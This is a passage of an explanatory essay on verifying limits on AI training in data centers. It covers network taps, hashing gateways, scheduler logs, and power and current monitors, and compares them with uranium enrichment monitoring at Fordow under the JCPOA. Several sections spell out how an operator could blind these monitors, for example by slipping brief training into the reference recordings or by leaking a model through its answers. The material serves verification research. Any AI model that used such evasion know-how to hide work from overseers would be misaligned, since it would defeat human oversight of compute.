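An operator could also split one model across pods by layers, with each pod passing its intermediate results to the next. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a chain of 128 pods would process only 12.5 tokens a second under their limit. Even with a hundredfold improvement, the chain would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) finds that compressing the intermediate results reduces quality only slightly and can be combined with infrequent exchange. But the largest model in those experiments had a billion parameters, about 1/400 as many as Llama.

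Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that training the largest models over the internet is technically feasible, but that the groups now doing decentralized training are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. That shortage would not constrain a company that already owns the chips, which is the verifier's concern. Such a company could also build fast links between its sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a feasible training run across 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. A limit would therefore have to cover the cables between buildings as well.

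### Taps on the links between servers

If the operator needs a fast network for legitimate work, the verifier could try to record what passes over it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps, devices that copy random samples of the data moving between chips or servers. The samples would include kernels, the small programs the chips run. Trusted computers would compare the samples with the work the operator had declared.

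Taps between chips would reveal the most, but engineers would have to modify proprietary links that carry terabytes a second. Links between servers carry about 100 GB a second and are easier to modify. A tap there would miss traffic between chips inside a server, but in a conventional large training job the gradients have to cross between servers, so the tap should still capture the most useful evidence.

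A network tap would have to discard nearly all the data it captures. At 100 GB a second, it would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so Baker and colleagues propose sampling the data at random or analyzing it on the spot.

Both sides would have to trust the taps. The operator would worry that a tap might steal a model or sabotage the cluster, and the verifier would worry that the operator might alter the recordings. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree on one simple, open design, then scan the finished devices and take some apart. The operator would limit what the taps could transmit, and the verifier would inspect their enclosures for tampering. The analysis would run on computers that both sides had secured.

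Encryption can make the samples unreadable. The operator could release the keys only to computers it supervises, or leave the chips' encryption off during normal work. But O'Gara and colleagues suggest enforcing an adjustable cap by encrypting all traffic between chips and limiting which chips receive the keys. A regulator who wanted to use both this method and the taps would have to arrange for the taps' data to be decrypted.

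A network monitor can still see the volume and destination of encrypted traffic. Regular, heavy exchanges between servers that supposedly run separate copies of a model would be suspicious, although an operator could try to disguise the pattern.

Baker and colleagues say the taps still have to be designed, or suitable existing ones found. They describe checking that a cluster ran only the declared code as "an unsolved problem". Recognizing a large training job may be easier than confirming every detail of a declaration, but the verifier would need to test its methods against operators trying to hide such a job.

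### Fingerprinting what enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues would put their device where the data center's network connects to outside networks. The device would compute hashes of all the data that passes through it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data and does not reveal the contents. The verifier would receive only the hashes. The operator would store the data and later have to produce any pieces the verifier selects, for a secure facility to check against the declared work. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

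This design does not require both sides to trust the same processor. Optical splitters divide the light in a fiber and give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the operator has not changed them.

The device normally sits just inside the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic, so it hashes readable data. If the internal links are also encrypted, it hashes the encrypted data, and the operator keeps the keys for later checks.

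Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in software at about 39 Mb/s, while a typical link at the edge of a data center runs at 100 Gb/s. They have not built the hardware, but expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

Even a perfect version would not record the switch itself, because a training job on one site keeps its traffic inside the building. In the earlier example with 70 billion parameters, each copy of the model sends up to 280 GB at every step, all over the back-end network. The training text is small by comparison. A trillion tokens at 17 bits each take up about 2.1 terabytes, which one 100 Gb/s link could bring in within three minutes. That transfer could happen months before the job begins, and the finished model can stay on site.

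Outgoing traffic might fall during the job because fewer chips would be answering users, but it also falls every night when users sleep.

The device is meant to stop an operator from secretly removing the results. If the operator served the new model to customers, its answers would pass through the gateway, and rerunning the same requests on the declared model should give different answers. The verifier might therefore discover the training only when the operator used the model, long after the switch.

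Some information could still leave unnoticed, hidden in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst case of 40 Mb/s for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect this rate to fall as computation becomes more exactly reproducible. The design also assumes that the gateway is the only way out, which inspectors would have to verify themselves, just as they have to check that no pipe bypasses an enrichment monitor.

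### What scheduler records could add

The scheduler's records could show the switch more directly than either device, because they can list which servers each job ran on and for how long. If 256 servers started the same job at 11 p.m. and stopped at 7 a.m., a verifier would want an explanation.

O'Gara and colleagues note that management software already gives operators detailed information about how a cluster is configured. They question whether regulators could rely on this information, because tampering may be easy and data centers use tools from different suppliers. Even an unaltered record contains the operator's own description of each job. The operator could label a training job as a test of the serving system or run it outside the scheduler.

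If the operator sent the verifier a hash of each hour's records as soon as the hour ended, the operator could not rewrite them after learning of an inspection. The "mailbox" for declarations at enrichment plants has a similar purpose. But hashing would not reveal records that were already false when the operator hashed them.

Taps could provide the independent check. Suppose that a cluster has 2,000 servers, all with taps, and that an undeclared job uses 256 of them. If the verifier examines recordings from 20 servers chosen at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the job is about

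(1 − 256 ÷ 2,000)^20 = 0.065, or 6.5 percent

The other 93.5 percent of the time, at least one recording would come from a server in the job. To detect the switch, the operator must not know which servers the verifier will choose, and the analysis must be able to identify training from a recording. The verifier could also compare the recordings with the scheduler's records and look for contradictions, such as heavy traffic on a server listed as idle.

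### Are slow links like removed pipes?

Slow links between pods have a similar effect to removing Fordow's crossover pipes, because the operator would have to install faster equipment before training a large model in the usual way. Inspectors could treat an undeclared fast cable as a violation even if it had never carried any data.

However, slowing a link still lets some data through, whereas removing a pipe stops the gas completely. Training with infrequent exchanges is closer to batch recycling, which the JCPOA had to guard against with enrichment measurements and a limit on Iran's uranium stock. An AI agreement would also need more than slow links, such as a limit on the total number of chips or monitoring of what they run.

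Scher and Thiergart's switchable equipment is also more like a closed valve than a removed pipe, because the fast connection is already in place. Inspectors therefore have to know the switch's position at all times, not just during their visits. Permanently slow equipment would remove that need but make loading models impractical.

Either kind of equipment would be easy to replace if a government left the agreement. Scher and Thiergart cite the American withdrawal from the JCPOA as an example of a political change that could end such limits. Koopmanschap and Barten would keep a complete shutdown as a last resort. A shutdown is closer to the JCPOA's ban on all nuclear material at Fordow, but it would also end the cluster's legitimate work.

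A declared network layout corresponds to the design information questionnaire (DIQ). Declaring the layout works well for a cluster divided into pods, because the operator would have to depart from it to speed up the links. In January 2023 inspectors at Fordow found a similar departure, a connection that differed from the DIQ. But in a cluster with a fast network throughout, the cables match the declaration whether the chips are serving users or training a model.

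The operator could declare which groupings the scheduler was allowed to make, as Iran had to declare Fordow's "operational modes". An inspector would need the scheduler's records and recordings from the back-end network to check that declaration, because the cables don't show the groupings.

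## Can power draw and chip telemetry reveal the switch?

Chips draw power differently in training than in inference, even when the cabling hasn't changed. In tests on single chips and on servers with up to eight chips, researchers distinguished the two with about 97 percent accuracy or better. They have so far tested this only in simulation for clusters of thousands of chips.

### Why training has a rhythm

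A model answers a request in two steps. It first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. Then it writes the answer token by token (decoding), at a speed that depends mostly on how fast the chip can read its memory. A busy server handles many requests together that start and finish at different times, so its power draw varies irregularly.

Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. The chip runs training data through the model in the forward pass, then calculates the gradients in the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation. The optimizer then updates the parameters. This step is mostly memory traffic, so the chip briefly draws less current.

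When many chips train one model, they stop calculating while they exchange gradients, so their power draw falls and rises together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put this cycle at about a second and the power drop at about 30 percent, based on published measurements.

A snapshot of a chip's load cannot distinguish training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of inference and similar work on one type of chip (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). In 101 of them, the ratio of calculation to memory traffic was in the range typical of training. Researchers therefore try to recognize training by how the signal changes over time.

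### Learning from examples of training

Rahman and Tajdari took one reading a second from nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop model to the B200, a data-center chip. The runs included training, inference and other heavy workloads, such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They fitted a random forest, which classifies each 30-second window of data by combining the results of many decision trees.

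The classifier correctly labeled 98.2 percent of the windows from runs outside its training data, and it mistook about 3 percent of non-training work for training. When Rahman and Tajdari withheld every example from one type of chip, it still classified ordinary work on that type with more than 99 percent accuracy. But a classifier trained on a single consumer chip often did worse than chance on data-center chips. A verifier might therefore not need new examples for each new chip, as long as the existing ones cover several types.

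The operator's software reads these counters, so it could report false values or replay old ones. The enrichment monitor has a similar weakness when its pressure signal comes from the operator's gauge. Rahman and Tajdari's result therefore assumes security hardware that would protect the readings, sign them, and confirm that nobody had replaced the monitoring program. They checked the power counter on one desktop computer against a plug-in meter. During ordinary work, the meter's reading rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt that the chip reported. This supports the counter's accuracy, but an operator could still falsify later readings.

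A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring a chip's supply current with its own external sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip to pick up the current's magnetic field. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, at about ten million samples a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55 percent.

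A much slower probe, taking 38,000 samples a second, worked nearly as well, with 95 percent accuracy. This may matter to operators because researchers have used physical measurements of chips to recover a model's design and even its parameters. A slower probe might reveal less about the model, although Gargiulo and Kulp did not test that.

The inference recordings contain only prompt processing, without the token-by-token generation that takes up much of a real server's time. The 17 models include three sizes of Qwen3, so a model new to the classifier could have been closely related to one in its examples. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, but if a job's steps were as long as Llama 3.1 405B's 6.2 seconds, some five-second recordings would contain no update.

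### Comparing the current with declared work

Both classifiers have to learn from examples of training workloads. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor that needs no such examples. The operator declares what the chip will run, the verifier records the current while the chip runs it, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from that recording. Inspectors at an enrichment plant use the design information questionnaire (DIQ) in much the same way.

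Kimpson used a clamped coil to record 23.4 hours of current from one H200. All the AI work used one small model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was prefill, decoding and idling. The recordings also include undisguised training, training that Kimpson disguised in five ways, and work unrelated to AI.

The monitor describes each five-second window with 25 numbers, such as how much of the signal lies in each frequency range. It scores the window with an isolation forest, which splits the data at random until each window is separated from the rest. An unusual window takes fewer splits to isolate, so it gets a higher score. Kimpson fitted the forest only to declared work and set the score threshold so that 5 percent of the windows in separate recordings of declared work would exceed it. A new window starts every second, and the alarm goes off when three of five successive windows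 exceed the threshold.

On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 192 short episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, inside declared inference. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected the other 188. In 47 of those 188, an alarm was already active when the episode began. For the remaining 141, the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds, close to the minimum that the three-window rule allows.

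The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm came. Declared inference lasted only 0.475 hours and produced no alarm. That is too short to establish a low false-alarm rate during inference, which could be as high as 6.3 an hour (the 95 percent upper confidence bound). The test day also included no prefill.

Across all five disguises, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training. However, the scores overlapped slightly, with declared work between 0.39 and 0.68 and everything else between 0.66 and 0.71. Some disguises lowered detection considerably in the earlier studies, and Kimpson did not test the one that had lowered it most.

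### Loud and silent failures

The verifier's reference consists of the recordings used to train the forest and those used to set the threshold. Kimpson changed each set to see how the monitor would fail.

When both parts contained only decoding, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless in that state, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and record the missing work.

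Kimpson then added idling to the recordings used to set the threshold but not to those used to fit the forest. Because the forest had not been fitted on idle chips, it gave those windows high scores. The threshold has to leave 95 percent of the declared windows below it, so it rose from 0.57 to 0.79. Training also scored below the new threshold, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It raised no alarm on declared work either, so a verifier watching only for alarms would have seen no sign of a problem.

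Nobody had cheated in either case. A dishonest operator could cause a silent failure on purpose by training while the verifier records the reference. The threshold recordings consisted of 340 windows, about 28 minutes. Adding 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, was enough to hide the run that was hardest to detect, because

18 ÷ (340 + 18) = 5.0 percent

and the threshold ignores the top 5 percent of scores. Training among the recordings that the forest learns from also blinds the monitor, since the forest then treats training as normal. At a share of 7 percent, it no longer flagged another run of the same kind.

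### Why the verifier must witness the recording

The reference recording has to come from the operator's own chip, and the operator controls what that chip runs, so the verifier must be sure that nothing else is running during the recording. Kimpson compares this with checking nuclear warheads against a template, where inspectors must first establish that the template is a real warhead. The paper does not set out a procedure for ruling out other work on the chip. The verifier could perhaps load the inference software and supply the requests itself, but it would still need to trust the computer that starts them.

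The monitor's reference data has to come from more than one session. Kimpson built small references from about four minutes of decoding on a single day, and with these the monitor flagged an average of 29 percent of the decoding recorded on other days. With the full reference, which drew on several days, it flagged 0.6 percent of decoding on the test day. The reference also has to include every kind of declared work. When Kimpson left out prefill, the monitor flagged all prefill activity.

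Even a carefully made reference needs testing, because an absence of alerts could mean either that the operator is honest or that the monitor can't detect training. The verifier can check by running a job it knows to be training. The working monitor flagged 100 percent of such training, while the one that had failed silently because of the idle recordings flagged 0.17 percent.

A verifier has to test the monitor with known training that resembles what an operator might try to hide. After Kimpson added the 90 seconds of training to the threshold recordings, the monitor now missed the hardest run completely but still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary, open training. A verifier who tested it only with open training would have concluded that it worked.

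### From one chip to thousands

Kimpson's model is about 2,400 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and it ran on a single chip, so it exchanged no gradients with other chips. The physical cause of the signal should carry over to larger models, which also need backward passes and updates, but the boundaries that classifiers learn may not. Kimpson fitted two classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applied them to new recordings from the same type of chip. One labeled all the declared prefill as training. The other labeled only 2.4 percent of it as training but missed one of the hidden training runs entirely.

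A commercial operator would also have much more to declare. It might serve dozens of models, with demand that changes by the hour, and the reference would have to cover all of them. Kimpson did not test how much more recording this would require. A new model or a software update might require another witnessed session.

False alarms grow with the number of probes. At one alarm per chip in 8.8 hours, 1,000 chips would produce

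1,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 = 2,727 alarms a day

Monitoring 20 randomly chosen chips would reduce this to about 55 a day, and, as with network taps, the sample would probably still include a chip from any large hidden job. The verifier could also wait until several chips raised an alarm together, because a large job would start on hundreds of them at once. But a harmless change, such as new serving software, could also affect hundreds of chips at once.

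More chips can also make training easier to recognize. Rahman and Tajdari disguised training on servers with up to eight chips and still detected at least 99.6 percent of it, partly because communication between the chips added to the signal. Their largest training runs used models with 70 billion parameters. They did not test jobs that spanned several servers.

### One meter for a whole data center

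A single meter on the power supply could replace thousands of probes. Synchronized training should be visible on that meter because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. If 10,000 chips fluctuate in step, their combined swing is 10,000 times that of one chip. If they fluctuate independently, the combined swing grows only with the square root of the number of chips, so it is about 100 times that of one chip.

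To test this, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data center in which either a large training job or an inference workload used 90 percent of the AI power. Smaller training jobs ran in the background in both cases. Their detector splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and searches for a strong frequency that shifts only slowly from one piece to the next. It allows some shifting because a real job speeds up and slows down, for example when a chip overheats.

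The detector found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of the recordings without a large training job. It needed a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection dropped to 33 percent because the meter was too slow to follow a cycle that lasts about a second.

A 1 percent false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day, since a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. Training runs last much longer than five minutes, so the verifier can combine evidence from many recordings. A test that combined a full day's recordings raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training job. It flagged 87 percent of the runs in the hardest case that Kimpson and colleagues simulated.

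These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. The simulated training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the simulated inference themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. They deliberately made it noisy, so real inference might be easier to distinguish from training. They measured only one real chip, an A100, and the training cycle changed its power draw by only a few watts out of about 370. Large swings should appear only when many chips wait for each other.

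The detector searches for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Llama 3.1 405B's 6.2-second training step is outside that range, although shorter rhythms within the step might still show up. The verifier could search for slower cycles by using longer pieces of the recording. Training methods that exchange updates only occasionally may be a bigger problem, because separate groups of chips would no longer have to stay synchronized. Kimpson and colleagues did not test such methods.

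A regular cycle can have causes other than training. Offline inference can process batches at a steady pace, and the A100's power controller produced a slow oscillation whenever the chip's load varied. Some data centers may also install batteries or similar equipment to smooth their demand on the grid, which could flatten the cycle before it reaches the meter. The verifier would then have to put a meter between that equipment and the chips. If an agreement allowed small training jobs, the detector would find those too, but it couldn't measure their size.

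### How much computation could a power meter miss?

Some proposed agreements would cap the total computation in a training run. Every operation uses energy, so metering power puts some limit on how much computation an operator can hide. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that this limit is weak, because some operations use far more energy than others. On an A100, the measured energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format.

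Suppose the verifier knows how many operations the declared work contains and which number format it uses. Each operation could still cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, mostly because of differences in the data. The verifier has to accept an energy total that fits the higher cost. If the true cost is the lower one, the difference could pay for hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each. When declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity, the hidden work could reach

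0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16

On this scale, 1 is everything the chip could compute in the same time in the declared format. The 0.26 reflects uncertainty about how much power the chip uses for things other than calculation. The total can exceed 1 because the chip can run hidden operations in a simpler format up to twice as fast. A declared share of 42 percent is the worst case, because a smaller share leaves less uncertain energy to conceal hidden work and a larger one leaves the chip less free time.

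The figure of 1.16 is for the case where every uncertainty favors the operator at once. When Kimpson and colleagues tried to hide work on a real chip without changing the total energy, they reached 0.41. So the true limit for this chip is somewhere between the two, and even 0.41 is too large for a verifier to ignore.

The bound would fall to 0.34 if the verifier could rerun the declared work on a similar chip and knew the original chip's clock speed. It would fall further, to 0.059, if the verifier could also assume that the hidden work was a realistic piece of a language model and that the chip was warm and in use throughout. However, nobody yet has a dependable way to read the clock speed without trusting the operator, and if the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, rerunning the work would leave the bound at about 1.

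These numbers describe one type of chip, and no equivalent figures exist for a whole facility. If 0.059 applied to each of 10,000 chips, the hidden work could still equal the full capacity of 590 chips.

### How does this compare with the OLEM?

An online enrichment monitor (OLEM) is attached to the outside of a steel pipe, and a current probe is attached to the outside of a power cable. Both measure a physical signal continuously, and people have to investigate any anomaly. Kimpson likens the chip monitor's alarms to anomalies under IAEA safeguards. An alarm does not establish a violation, because the operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declaration.

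The OLEM measures enrichment, which the JCPOA limited directly, so a correct reading of 20 percent was a violation whatever the reason. A chip's current is only a sign of the work it is doing. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged every window of a run that calculated updates but discarded them, and so never trained a model. An agreement could prohibit all undeclared work, which would make the alarm evidence of a breach, but operators would then have to declare every test and repair job.

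Following up an alarm is also harder in a data center. Inspectors can check a doubtful OLEM reading with a gas sample, but they can't take an equivalent sample of a training job. The verifier would have to rely on the scheduler's records, recordings from network taps or a rerun of the declared work, and by then the chips might be serving users again.

Either instrument can start from a false baseline. If inspectors set an OLEM's background from the declared enrichment level, its first reading will match the declaration even if the declaration is false. Similarly, if a current monitor's reference includes hidden training, later training of the same kind can match the reference. Inspectors can expose the first error with a gas sample and the second with a run of known training.

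Current is a better signal of a regrouping than enrichment is. An OLEM on the product pipe would probably have missed the changed connection at Fordow, but the current that chips draw changes when they move from serving users to training, because the work is different. The exception is reinforcement learning, because chips generating answers for a training job could draw the same current as chips serving customers.
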